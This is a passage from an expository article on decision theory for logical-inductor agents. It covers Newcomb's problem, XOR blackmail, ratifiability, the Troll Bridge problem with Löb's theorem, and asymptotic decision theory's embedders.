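Now give the predictor enough computing time to run the agent's program to the end, including the check that decides whether to explore. It then knows the action exactly, and $I(A_n = 1)$ takes the place of $P_n(A_n = 1)$ in the formula:

$$U_n = 10\,I(A_n = 1) - I(A_n = 1) = 9\,I(A_n = 1).$$

With the perfect predictor, one-boxing pays 9 and two-boxing pays 0, even on exploration steps, so LIEDT and LICDT both learn to one-box. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.02, they average 8.91 per round, the same as a habitual one-boxer would get from the fallible predictor. In either version of the problem, an agent that one-boxes on a share $p$ of rounds averages $10p - p = 9p$ once the inductor has learned that share. Any given habit therefore earns the same in both versions, but the agent can learn from exploration steps which habit is better only when the predictor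 is perfect.

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect for this to work. Suppose it always predicts the agent's normal action correctly, but predicts an exploration step only with probability $q$ and otherwise predicts the normal action. With these payoffs, a habitual one-boxer gets 9 by one-boxing and an average of $10(1-q)$ by exploring two-boxing, so it keeps one-boxing if $q$ is above 0.1. A habitual two-boxer gets 0 by two-boxing and an average of $10q - 1$ by exploring one-boxing, so it switches under the same condition. The predictor does need some information about exploration steps that the agent's own inductor lacks.

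LICDT's one-boxing is odd for a causal rule, since the predictor fills the box before the agent acts. But LICDT learns about causes only from exploration, which serves as a randomized trial, and in this trial the money appears whenever the agent one-boxes and never when it two-boxes. According to *When to take one box, when to take two*, Schmidt reached a similar conclusion about Newcomb's problem itself in 1998, arguing that a version with a highly accurate predictor is best viewed as a case of backward causation, although the scenario involves none in the ordinary sense.

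### An opponent that imitates the agent

The prisoner's dilemma causes the same trouble when the other player tries to copy the agent. Garrabrant considers an opponent with about as much computing power as the agent, which predicts the agent's move and makes the same move. If the agent starts out cooperating, so does the opponent. When the agent defects on an exploration step, the opponent can't foresee it and still cooperates. The agent does better by defecting, so it learns to defect. The opponent then comes to predict defection and defects more and more often, but the agent regards this as independent of its own choice.

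Suppose each player gets 3 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The opponent cooperates with probability $q$, the probability that the agent's inductor assigns to the agent cooperating. The expected payoff is $3q$ for cooperating and $4q + (1-q) = 1 + 3q$ for defecting. Defecting is therefore better by 1 for every $q$, just as two-boxing was. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, an agent that normally cooperates would average 2.98 per round, while the agent that learns from exploration ends up averaging 1.02.

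If the opponent were an exact copy that explored on the same rounds and in the same way, each exploratory defection would meet another defection. The imitator's moves lack this correlation with the agent's on exactly the rounds from which the agent learns.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

Extra computing power does not reliably protect an agent from these losses, and in the problem called Agent Simulates Predictor it appears to hurt the agent. The agent can think for longer than the predictor, so it has time to work out what the predictor did. Once it knows whether the first box is full, it no longer regards the prediction as depending on its choice, and takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this by more abstract reasoning, without simulating the whole agent, so it leaves the first box empty.

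*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* works out two cases for agents that reason by proof, crediting Gary Drescher with a statement of the problem and Vladimir Slepnev with a formal model. The payoffs are $1,000,000 and $1,000. One party uses Peano arithmetic and can search for proofs of any length. The other can search only up to some large length $N$, but uses the stronger axioms of ZFC set theory, which prove that every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true.

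In the favorable case, the agent uses ZFC and the predictor uses Peano arithmetic. The agent can quickly prove that it one-boxes if and only if the predictor finds a proof that it does, and therefore that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. As long as ZFC is consistent, the agent can't prove that one-boxing pays more than that or that two-boxing pays at least that much. The agent one-boxes, and the predictor proves this and fills the box.

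In the unfavorable case, the agent and the predictor swap places. The predictor's search is now finite, so the agent can follow it step by step in Peano arithmetic and prove what the prediction is. If the box is full, the agent proves that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. If it is empty, the agent proves that two-boxing pays $1,000 and finds no proof of anything better. The agent therefore two-boxes either way. The predictor can prove this too, so the box is empty and the agent gets $1,000.

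A commenter pointed out that the agent in the unfavorable case cannot prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so one could argue that the agent is right to two-box. Without grounds for trusting the prediction, it has no reason to pay for a good one. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent proves that one-boxing would pay nothing and has no proof that it would pay $1,000,000.

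This defense is less convincing for an agent that learns from experience. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) adapts the problem to logical inductors. The agent computes stage $n$ of the inductor, while the predictor has time to compute only an earlier stage $g(n)$. The contrast between strong axioms and long computation disappears, because an inductor that runs long enough learns to trust stronger proof systems. The predictor might fill the box whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%. If the agent settles on one action, the predictor eventually forecasts it correctly every time except on exploration steps. If $g(n)$ is small enough, the agent can also see exactly what the predictor will do.

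With $\varepsilon$ at 0.02, a habitual one-boxer would one-box on 99% of rounds. The predictor would fill the box every time, and the agent would average $1,000,010. But the agent would get $1,001,000 whenever it explored two-boxing, because the predictor can't foresee rare exploration steps. So LIEDT and LICDT learn to two-box and then average $990. Asymptotic decision theory, which needs no exploration steps, was designed partly to one-box here. Policy selection also one-boxes if it uses a stage early enough that the predictor can compute it too.

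Some researchers doubt that an agent ought to one-box against every weak predictor. A "predictor" could be a single line of code that always leaves the box empty, with a comment saying that it predicts the agent will two-box. One-boxing against this program would be pointless. Some predictors must therefore be too weak for the agent to care about, but the problem does not determine where the cutoff is. The version above is harder to dismiss, because its predictor is accurate in the long run and responds to the agent's habits.

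### XOR blackmail

In Newcomb's problem, the agent does better when the predictor can foresee exploration, but in XOR blackmail, LICDT loses money when the predictor foresees exploration perfectly. "XOR" is the exclusive "or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

A disaster $D_n$ happens on 1% of rounds, and the agent cannot predict when. An AI researcher can predict both the disaster and the agent, and uses this to try to extract money. The researcher sends the agent a letter asking for payment if exactly one of two things is true: the disaster will happen, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. The disaster costs 2 and the payment costs 1. With $A_n = 1$ for paying and $A_n = 0$ for refusing, the utility is

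$$U_n = -I(A_n = 1) - 2\,I(D_n).$$

If the agent always pays, it receives a letter on the 99% of rounds without a disaster, and loses $0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 2 = 1.01$ per round on average. If it always refuses, it receives a letter only when the disaster is coming, and loses 0.02 per round on average. Causal decision theory is supposed to recommend refusing, because the payment has no effect on the disaster. Evidential decision theory is supposed to recommend paying, because once the letter has arrived, paying is evidence that no disaster is coming.

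Setting this up with logical inductors takes some care because the agent needs to know whether it has received a letter, but the researcher must know the agent's response before deciding whether to send one. abramdemski handles this with a simulated copy of the agent whose deductive process contains the letter whether or not the researcher sends it. The researcher checks what the copy does and whether the disaster is coming, then decides whether to send the real letter.

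Demski proved that LICDT converges to paying whenever it receives a letter, apart from exploration steps. LICDT judges each action by what happens when it explores that action. When it has a letter and explores paying, it loses only 1, because the researcher foresaw the payment and would not have sent the letter if there were a disaster. When it has a letter and explores refusing, there is always a disaster, and it loses 2. The inductor learns both facts accurately, so LICDT values paying 1 higher than refusing.

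The randomized trial fails here because the agent sees only the rounds on which a letter arrives. Its action helps determine which rounds those are, so the explored payments and the explored refusals come from different sets of rounds. Over all rounds, the disaster is equally common whatever the agent does. LICDT can't use this fact, because it has already updated on having the letter.

The blackmail would fail if the researcher could still foresee the disaster but could predict the agent's response only as well as the agent's own inductor can. If the agent normally pays, it gets letters on rounds without a disaster, and an unexpected refusal saves it 1. If it normally refuses, the letters come with disasters, and paying would only add to the loss. Exploration favors refusing in both cases. Demski stated, without a full proof, that LIEDT and LICDT both pay a perfect blackmailer and refuse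 a fallible one, and that both one-box against a perfect predictor and two-box against a fallible one. The supposedly evidential and causal rules give the same answers, which depend on whether the predictor can foresee exploration.

### Refusing for a bad reason

Demski later found an exception, which involves the exploration rule that doesn't use $S_n$. With two actions, an agent that assigns one of them a probability above $1 - \varepsilon$ takes the other. Under this rule, both kinds of agent can refuse to pay the perfect blackmailer, as long as the disaster is much rarer than $\varepsilon$.

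Suppose for contradiction that the agent pays on at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all rounds. A letter arrives only if the agent is going to pay or the disaster is coming. Since payments are much more common than disasters, almost every letter is followed by a payment. The agent learns this, and on receiving a letter it becomes more than $1 - \varepsilon$ sure that it will pay. The exploration rule then makes it refuse, so it gets letters only when the disaster is coming and can't be paying as often as assumed. The agent therefore pays on less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of rounds. On most rounds, the researcher simulates the agent, finds that it would refuse, and sends nothing.

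This argument works only if the disaster is very rare. If the agent pays on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of rounds and disasters happen on a fraction $\delta$, it could refuse as many as $\delta/(\varepsilon + \delta)$ of the letters, and this share must be below $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.02, $\delta$ must be below about 0.0004. The exception would not help an agent facing the original problem, where the disaster happens on 1% of rounds.

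Where it does apply, the agent refuses for the absurd reason that it is too confident it will pay. Demski called this reasoning "bonkers", and the same rule does real harm in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

In that version, the agent can see whether the first box is full before it chooses. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that an agent following evidential decision theory would two-box here, because it can already see the money and learns nothing more about the box from its choice. But many of his students agreed that their arguments for one-boxing applied to this version too. An agent that could commit before the prediction should clearly commit to one-boxing.

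Suppose that a perfect predictor fills the box only if the agent would one-box on seeing it full. The agent then one-boxes every time it sees a full box. If this happened infinitely often, its probability of one-boxing on seeing a full box would approach 1. That probability would eventually exceed $1 - \varepsilon$, and the exploration rule would then make the agent two-box. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty. The agent therefore sees only finitely many full boxes. After the last one, every box is empty because the predictor finds each time that the rule would make the agent two-box if the box were full. Demski thinks other exploration rules do only slightly better.

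### Ratifiability

LIEDT's two-boxing seems less strange when compared with an older rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, that an agent should make only ratifiable choices. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best to an agent that expects to make it. One-boxing against a fallible predictor is not ratifiable, because an agent that is sure it will one-box expects the first box to be full and would then do better to take the second box as well. Two-boxing is ratifiable, because an agent that is sure it will two-box expects the first box to be empty and still wants the second.

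Jeffrey introduced ratifiability to make evidential decision theory agree with causal decision theory in cases where the two seemed to conflict. In LIEDT, ratifiability follows from the inductor's self-knowledge and isn't a separate requirement, because the agent already knows how likely it is to take each action when it compares the actions' expected utilities.

The agent's knowledge of its own policy screens off its action from the prediction, so the action provides no further evidence about what the predictor forecast. In Demski's version of Newcomb's problem, the prediction is $p$, and the agent knows $p$. It therefore learns nothing new about the first box from whether it one-boxes or two-boxes on a particular round. Philosophers have long defended evidential decision theory in a similar way. If a gene causes both a craving for cigarettes and cancer, a person who notices the craving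 already has evidence of the gene, and smoking adds none.

Informal discussions of Newcomb's problem usually assume that an evidential agent will treat its action as evidence about the prediction. Demski argued that this presupposes an answer to the problem of logical uncertainty. The predictor may have based its prediction on facts the agent also knows, such as the agent's source code, so that the agent is uncertain only about what follows from them. The correlation between action and prediction is then logical, and whether the agent believes in it depends on how it handles logical uncertainty. A logical inductor handles it in a way that removes the correlation with any predictor that knows no more about the agent's action than the agent does.

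Some problems have no ratifiable action. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins differ. If that player faces a skilled predictor, being sure of showing heads makes tails look better, and vice versa. The usual solution is to let the agent randomize, since a 50% chance of each is ratifiable. A logical-inductor agent can end up in a similar position without randomizing. Whenever it leans towards one action, the other looks better, so its probabilities stay near the point where the two are tied, and its action is hard to predict.

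Simpler learning algorithms have the same limitation. Many reinforcement learning agents estimate the value of each action from the rewards that followed it and favor the action with the highest estimate. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarizes a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues about environments that respond to the agent's policy. In these environments, such agents can converge only to ratifiable policies and may fail to converge to the optimal one. The loss in Newcomb's problem can therefore affect any agent that judges its actions separately and learns their values by trying them, not just agents that use betting markets.

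### How far LIEDT and LICDT coincide

Evidential and causal reasoning provably agree for certain agents that know their own policies, but the proof only covers agents without logical uncertainty. Demski modeled the agent with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which arrows can represent causes. The agent chooses a probability for each action, then acts according to those probabilities. The proof assumes that every action has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, that the agent knows these probabilities when it compares its actions, and that nothing except these probabilities directly influences which action it takes.

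Under these assumptions, the two theories allow the same choices of probabilities. They can disagree only if the action is evidence about its own causes, since evidential decision theory counts this evidence and causal decision theory ignores it. An agent that knows its own probabilities gets no such evidence from its action. Both theories then recommend two-boxing against a fallible predictor and defecting against a copy whose random choices are independent of the agent's.

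In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (abramdemski, 2018), Demski called implementability, his assumption about outside influences, the hardest to accept. The assumption fails if the predictor can foresee the agent's random choices without being an effect of them. Evidential decision theory then one-boxes and causal decision theory two-boxes, as philosophers usually expect. Demski responded that an agent that learns about causes by experiment would come to treat such a predictor as an effect of its action. He had proposed this as a general rule, the "law of logical causality", which says that an agent should treat an event as caused by its action if learning about the event would change the agent's probability for that action. LICDT in effect follows this rule when it one-boxes against a perfect predictor and when it pays the perfect blackmailer.

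Researchers have proved much less about LIEDT and LICDT themselves. The convergence theorem for actions with fixed, unequal utilities covers Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where one-boxing always has utility 9 and two-boxing always has utility 0. It doesn't cover the fallible predictor, because the utilities change with $p$. A direct calculation shows that both rules two-box in that case.

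Demski conjectured that LIEDT and LICDT can converge to the same sets of action probabilities in a wider class of problems. In these problems, the payoff on each round depends only on the action and on the probabilities that the agent's own inductor gives to its actions, and the expected utilities vary continuously with those probabilities in the limit. Newcomb's problem with the fallible predictor is one example. More precisely, the conjecture is that if one rule converges to certain probabilities with some logical inductor, then there is a logical inductor with which the other rule converges to them as well.

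Even if the conjecture is true, the two rules might behave differently with the same inductor. A problem can have several stable sets of action probabilities, and the rules might settle on different ones, or one rule might never settle. Demski could not prove the conjecture, though he thought a proof might not be very hard. The conjecture also doesn't cover problems in which the payoff depends directly on whether the agent is exploring, where the two rules can score the same action differently.

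## The Troll Bridge problem

In the Troll Bridge problem, the payoff depends directly on whether the agent is exploring. The agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. A troll knows the agent's program and blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses because its exploration clause fired. With $S_n$ as the sentence that triggers exploration, the utility is

$$U_n = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if the agent stays} \\ 1 & \text{if it crosses and } S_n \text{ is false} \\ 0 & \text{if it crosses and } S_n \text{ is true.} \end{cases}$$

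Sam Eisenstat found the main results, at first in a purely logical form with no troll. The best-known account is Abram Demski's post *Troll Bridge*.

Crossing is the better habit. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and exploration picks both actions equally often, an agent that normally crosses averages 0.985 per round, compared with 0.495 for one that normally stays.

### A pessimist never finds out

Suppose an agent using LIEDT, the evidential rule, starts out believing that the bridge is dangerous. It then crosses only when it explores, and the troll blows up the bridge every time. The agent's estimate of the value of crossing falls to 0, so it continues to stay. In the five-and-ten problem, exploration corrected a mistaken fear of the better action, but here it confirms the fear.

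If the same agent starts out optimistic, about 98 of every 99 crossings are deliberate and safe, so it learns that crossing is worth about 0.99 and keeps crossing. LICDT, the causal rule, estimates the value of crossing from its exploratory crossings alone, so it eventually learns a value of 0, whatever it believed at first.

The LIEDT failure described so far depends on a bad start, as it would for many simple learning algorithms. Eisenstat showed a more serious failure, in which an agent can start with good beliefs, cross safely for a long time and still end up refusing to cross, because it uses Löb's theorem to prove that crossing is bad.

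### Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic can express statements about its own proofs. By Löb's theorem, if it proves "if $P$ is provable in Peano arithmetic, then $P$" for some statement $P$, then it also proves $P$.

This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "if $P$ is provable, then $P$", and we add "$P$ is false" as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that $P$ is not provable in Peano arithmetic. But the new axiom could cause a contradiction only if Peano arithmetic proved $P$, so the enlarged theory has in effect proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent, so Peano arithmetic proves $P$.

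### The purely logical version

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives Eisenstat's original example. In terms of the bridge, the agent crosses only if it proves that crossing is worth 1, and the troll blows up the bridge if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

Suppose it is provable that crossing is worth 0, and suppose that the agent crosses. It must have found a proof that crossing is worth 1. Together, the two proofs imply that it doesn't cross. But the agent's search is finite, so Peano arithmetic also proves that it does cross, and is therefore inconsistent. The troll then blows up the bridge, and crossing is worth 0. So if "crossing is worth 0" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable.

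Demski doesn't object to this agent's refusal to cross, because it could only know that the bridge is safe by proving its own logic consistent, which it can't do. But it is odd that the agent is certain the bridge would blow up if it crossed, as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

Eisenstat objects that the argument runs backwards, from effect to cause. The proof search causes the crossing, but the argument starts from the crossing and infers what the search must have found. This inference is valid, but it doesn't answer the question people have in mind when they ask what would happen if the agent crossed. With a causal diagram, one can answer that question by cutting the links between the action and its causes. Eisenstat noted that there was still no good equivalent for logic.

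The example was meant as a counterexample to a conjecture of Garrabrant's that proof length could pick out the real consequences of an action. If the agent searches only for proofs of length up to $n$, the proof that crossing is worth 0 has a length that grows only like $\log n$, while any proof that crossing is worth 1 must be longer than $n$. Choosing the consequence with the shorter proof therefore gives the wrong value for crossing.

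### The probabilistic version

Demski shows that an agent that weighs risks still refuses to cross, although it ought to do better because it doesn't need a proof that the bridge is safe. If it thought there was a 10% chance of an explosion, crossing would be worth 0.9 to it and staying only 0.5.

The agent in this version gives probability 1 to everything that Peano arithmetic proves and 0 to everything it refutes. It follows a form of the chicken rule, crossing if it gives crossing probability 0 and staying if it gives staying probability 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional expected utility, and stays in a tie. If the agent crosses because it gave crossing probability 0, the troll blows up the bridge.

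Let $X$ be the statement "if the agent crosses, its utility is 0". The argument goes as follows.

1. Suppose that $X$ is provable.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent is certain of whatever is provable, so if it compares the two actions, it scores crossing at 0 and staying at 0.5. It can't have crossed because crossing looked better. **It must have crossed because of the chicken rule.**
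4. The troll blows up the bridge in that case, so the agent's utility is 0.
5. Dropping the second supposition, if the agent crosses, its utility is 0. This is $X$.
6. Dropping the first supposition, if $X$ is provable, then $X$ is true.
7. All of this reasoning can take place in Peano arithmetic, so by Löb's theorem $X$ is provable.
8. The agent is therefore certain of $X$, scores crossing at 0 and stays.

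Most of the replies dispute the third line, which goes from "it is provable that crossing is bad" to "the agent crosses only by exploring". In this step, the chicken rule serves as exploration.

The agent would refuse to cross however small the loss from an explosion, because it is certain that crossing would lead to one. In Demski's numbers, crossing safely is worth 10 and staying is worth 0, and the agent would still stay if an explosion were worth −0.000001.

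Yet if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the troll never acts. The agent's probability of crossing could be 0 only if its logic proved that it would not cross, and then the agent would cross and its logic would be inconsistent. $X$ is true only because the agent doesn't cross, which makes the antecedent false. The agent believes nothing false, but it uses $X$ to predict what would happen if it crossed.

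In the comments, Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Demski's write-up of the purely logical version applies Löb's theorem while supposing that the agent crosses, which isn't valid in general. The argument above avoids this by dropping both suppositions before applying the theorem. Armstrong also noticed that the logical argument fails if the agent crosses by default when it has found no useful proof. Demski replied that the troll could then blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses by default. This change probably restores the argument, though Demski had not checked the new proof in detail, and it requires tailoring the troll to the agent.

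### An agent that changes its mind

For a logical inductor, "provable" becomes "proved by the deductive process by stage $n$", and the troll acts on exploration steps. The third line of the argument then holds only when $n is large enough. Once the deductive process has proved that crossing is worth 0, the inductor must score crossing below 0.5, though it doesn't have to become certain that the value is 0.

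If the argument holds, LIEDT may cross for a very long time, averaging 0.985 per round. Eventually the deductive process reaches the proof, and from then on the agent crosses only when exploring. Every new crossing therefore ends in an explosion, so the agent's experience is consistent with the proof.

Researchers have worked out this version less fully than the probabilistic one. Demski sketched it in a 2017 post without checking it in detail, and the later write-up leaves out the proof. He also concluded in the post that policy selection, in which an early stage of the inductor chooses the policy, fails here because the early stage eventually finds the proof too.

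One commenter on *Troll Bridge* objected that an agent with limited computing power might never find the proof, and that Löb's theorem applies to full Peano arithmetic, not to a limited search. Demski replied that the theorem has a bounded form, but agreed that this form needs extra assumptions, since a limited search may not find the right proof.

### A wealthy trader who wants to cross

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted the 2017 argument, in particular its use of "sufficiently large" and of Löb's theorem. He suggested checking the case where a trader with 90% of the initial wealth trades to make the agent cross. Such a trader might keep the price of a safe crossing high even after a proof that crossing is bad, and then the argument's third line would fail.

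Demski replied that if the inductor's probabilities jump to 1 as soon as a statement is proved, the proof would bankrupt the trader at once. For inductors that come to believe proved statements quickly but not immediately, Demski expected the same result but was less sure. *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) examined both cases and concluded that the first kind of inductor probably ends up refusing to cross.

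The standard inductor appears able to fail too, for a less obvious reason. Its algorithm scales down a trader's bets when the trader might lose more than its budget. Once a statement is proved, a bet on it can't lose in any possibility that remains open, so the algorithm doesn't scale it down. A trader with almost no money can then buy enough shares to outweigh the wealthy trader's bets. The proof therefore controls what the agent believes and does, as the Löb argument requires.

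This also affects the wealthy trader in the five-and-ten problem. If the deductive process proves that taking 10 pays 10, a small trader can overwhelm any bets against this. *Passing Troll Bridge* rejects as invalid an earlier argument that different inductors can settle on different actions in that problem. The paper doesn't present the problem as solved, because a suitable ordering of proofs may still be able to push any given inductor towards either action. The loophole wouldn't help with the sealed boxes, because no proof of the payoff arrives in time.

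To get an agent across the bridge, the post changes the inductor so that a trader's budget limits the number of shares it can trade, even on proved statements. It then adds a wealthy "enforcer" that bets on a safe crossing. The enforcer starts buying when the price drops below 51 cents and would spend all its money by 50.5 cents. As long as its money lasts, crossing has an expected value of at least 0.505, just above the 0.5 for staying, so the agent crosses on every non-exploration round.

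The enforcer shouldn't run out of money, because its bets are profitable. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, a share bought at 51 cents pays a dollar on about 98 of every 99 crossings, for an average profit of about 48 cents. Traders who bet against it keep losing and can't easily build up enough money to outbid it. Even given a proof that crossing is bad, the agent would no longer believe it, so the third line fails and Löb's theorem can't be used to derive the proof.

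The post assumes without proof that the other traders will very probably never catch up with a rich enough enforcer. This is similar to the result that gamblers who keep making losing bets eventually go broke. The post also assumes that the deductive process doesn't report explosions sooner than safe crossings.

The post describes this solution as "horribly hacky". The modified market is no longer a logical inductor, because an efficient trader can exploit it with rapidly growing bets on statements already proved. This may be a small loss, since according to the post all the theorems in *Logical Induction* still hold for the modified market. A larger problem is that the designer has to install a trader that favors crossing, which requires knowing in advance that crossing is the right answer.

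In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski objects to any solution that works by weakening the link between proof and belief. Strengthening the link makes the agent refuse to cross the bridge, but failing to believe a proved statement leaves free money for traders. There is therefore always a reason to strengthen the link, and no principle of good reasoning favors leaving it weak.

Using probabilities instead of proofs is not enough to avoid the problem either. Löb's theorem is also an obstacle for agents that must prove their future selves will act well, but Demski and colleagues credit Armstrong with noting in 2013 that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Eisenstat has also observed that Löb's theorem fails if "provable" is replaced with "has a probability of at least 0.95". However, the bridge argument uses ordinary provability, so it affects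 any agent that firmly believes what it can prove.

### Counterfactual beliefs that need not follow proofs

In 2021, Demski proposed changing how the agent evaluates its actions while still letting proofs constrain its beliefs. Under LIEDT, the value of crossing is a conditional expectation, so a proof of "if the agent crosses, its utility is 0" forces that value to 0. Demski's agent would instead choose its action using a separate counterfactual expectation of what would happen if it crossed.

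This is a subjective theory of counterfactuals. It imposes only some rules of coherence on an agent's counterfactual beliefs, and doesn't specify one correct account of what would have happened. Probability theory similarly requires the chances of rain and no rain to add up to 1, but doesn't determine how likely rain is. The most basic rule for counterfactuals is that if the agent believes $A$ would be true if $B$ were, and $B$ turns out to be true, then $A$ must be true too. Crossing the bridge can therefore prove a counterfactual belief about crossing wrong.

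The proposal blocks the third line of the argument. Suppose it is provable that crossing is worth 0. The agent's counterfactual value for crossing can still be 1, so it may cross deliberately. The troll then leaves the bridge alone, and it no longer follows that crossing is worth 0. Löb's theorem therefore doesn't apply, so the proof never appears and the conditional expectation stays high too. The counterfactual and conditional expectations actually agree, and differ only under the supposition that crossing is provably worth 0.

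Demski needs an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations to agree in fact because of an earlier argument that an agent for which they differ is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that it accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. A theory with only the basic rule doesn't ensure that they agree. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, 1 unit in the small box and 10 in the large one, an agent might believe that two-boxing always adds 1. If it one-boxes and gets 10, it concludes that two-boxing would have paid 11. A trader who bet that two-boxing would have paid 1 is right, but the agent didn't two-box, so nothing settles the bet. Unlike a conditional bet, it isn't refunded, so the trader probably loses the money for good and the agent's mistaken belief could last forever.

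Demski considered bringing back refunds with a special contract on "$A$ if $B$" that does not automatically respond to a proof that $B$ implies $A$. A trader who relied on the proof that crossing is bad would then profit only if the agent crossed and the bridge blew up. This approach would probably still require the chicken rule, and Demski admitted it sounded like "a huge hack". The post describes what a solution should do but doesn't construct one.

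The main drawback is that the agent's expectations about its actions can contradict what it has proved. Demski accepts this so that the agent can cross, and thinks repeated safe crossings are a better guide than the proof. A commenter worried that the problem would recur if the counterfactuals came from a separate reasoning system. The troll could then blow up the bridge when that system is inconsistent, and a system enough like Peano arithmetic would again prove that crossing is bad. Demski conceded that the proposal makes it permissible for a rational agent to cross but doesn't rule out refusing, which might still happen if the initial distribution of wealth among the traders is wrong.

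Another commenter suggested that the agent should stop thinking before it finds the proof. But it would need to know which thoughts to avoid without first having them. Demski also pointed out that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, when a logical inductor's beliefs may still be poor.

### Whether the test is fair

*Musings on Exploration* argues that Troll Bridge is an unfair test because it punishes exploration. Agents learn about causes by running experiments, and a troll could target almost any method of experimenting. If an agent adds a bonus to actions that would teach it something, the troll can blow up the bridge when the bonus is large. A troll that blew up the bridge whenever a person felt like trying something unusual might keep people off it too. The post first made an exception for Thompson sampling. After a reader objected, its author agreed that a troll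 could target that as well, by blowing up the bridge whenever the agent crosses even though crossing isn't its top-ranked action.

This is a good reply to the pessimistic agent, but it is less convincing against the Löb argument, in which the agent may have crossed safely many times and stops because of its own reasoning. Demski proposes two tests for a genuine Troll Bridge problem. The agent must refuse to cross whatever its initial beliefs, and there must still be a sense in which it could cross safely if it chose to. A simple learner that starts out optimistic keeps crossing, so the version that punishes exploration fails the first test. If the troll also punished any crossing without a record of earlier safe crossings, no agent could build up such a record, and the problem would fail the second test.

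Some defenders of proof-based agents call the problem unfair for a different reason. They think such an agent can sensibly regard its action as controlling whether Peano arithmetic is consistent, in which case its reasoning contains no mistake. A commenter argued roughly that if the agent crossed, it must have proved that crossing was a good idea, and so proved itself consistent, which only an inconsistent agent can do. Demski granted that this isn't obviously unreasonable.

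Demski's objection is stronger against the probabilistic agent, which could cross as a calculated risk. A chess player might see a way to force checkmate by putting the queen in danger, but reject it on the grounds that only a bad player would make that move and a bad player would then bungle the mate. This reasoning is circular if the only evidence of bad play is the move itself. Demski later accepted that a player with independent reasons to distrust the move could sensibly reason this way. The probabilistic agent has no such reason to think that crossing is a mistake.

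Demski doesn't expect such trolls to be common, but uses the problem to test theories of counterfactuals. The test may be too hard, in which case agents will have to live with the weakness. Simply dropping exploration and the chicken rule would bring back the five-and-ten problem, which Demski considers much more common. Even so, *Passing Troll Bridge* predicts that a true solution would somehow do without exploration steps.

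## Proposals that avoid exploration steps

LIEDT and LICDT need exploration because they can learn an action's value only by taking it. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes this problem as untaken actions not being observable. In late 2016, some months after the first work on LIEDT, researchers devised asymptotic decision theory (ADT), which gives the agent something it can check even for actions it never takes.

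### Embedders

An embedder is a candidate description of the environment, written as a function that takes an agent as input. If $F$ is an embedder and $a$ is an agent, then $F_n(a)$ is the payoff on round $n$ when $a$ is the agent in that environment. In the five-and-ten problem, the correct embedder returns the amount that $a$ takes.

The value of $F_n(a)$ is a mathematical fact. Let $a$ be the strategy of always taking 10. The deductive process can work out $F_n(a)$ even if the real agent takes 5 forever, so bets on it always settle. A wealthy trader who held the price of $F_n(a)$ near 0 would therefore lose money repeatedly. The same trader could hold $E_n(U_n \mid A_n = 10)$ near 0 indefinitely, because bets conditional on taking 10 are void when the agent takes 5.

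An embedder also determines where the inserted agent appears. In Newcomb's problem, one embedder might insert it only at the moment of choosing and keep the predictor's forecast about the real agent. Another might also insert it into the predictor's calculations. The two embedders imply different outcomes for one-boxing, so choosing an embedder amounts to choosing a theory of counterfactuals.

### How the agent chooses

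ADT starts with a finite list of embedders and a finite list of simple strategies, such as "always take 10". It assumes that the deductive process establishes each round's utility before the next round. $D$ denotes the agent's own program. On round $n$, the agent goes through four steps.

1. It discards embedders that misdescribe what it really gets. An embedder $F$ survives only if $|E_n(F_n(D)) - E_n(U_n)| < \delta_n$, where the tolerance $\delta_n$ shrinks towards zero. This test is the reality filter.
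2. It estimates the best score attainable in each survivor. The optimizer for $F$, written $m_F$, is an agent that copies whichever listed strategy $a$ has the highest $E_n(F_n(a))$ on that round. The score is $E_n(F_n(m_F))$.
3. It picks the survivor with the highest score.
4. It does what that embedder's optimizer does.

The five-and-ten problem with three embedders on the list shows why the agent needs both the filter and the optimism. The first embedder correctly assigns $5 to taking the $5 and $10 to taking the $10. The second is correct about the $5 but assigns $0 to taking the $10. The third is correct about the $10 but assigns $20 to taking the $5.

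If the agent habitually takes 5, the gloomy embedder passes the filter. The agent still acts on the correct embedder and takes 10, because the correct embedder's best score is 10 dollars and the gloomy one's is 5. The rosy embedder has the highest score of all, but if the agent acts on it, the agent takes 5 and gets 5 dollars instead of the 20 the embedder predicts, so the filter removes that embedder. The rosy embedder passes again once the agent settles on 10, so the agent may go back to it now and then. If the agent takes 5 with probability $p$, this embedder overestimates the agent's expected payoff by $15p$ dollars, so $p$ has to shrink along with the tolerance. In the long run the agent takes 10 on nearly every round, without any exploration step in its program.

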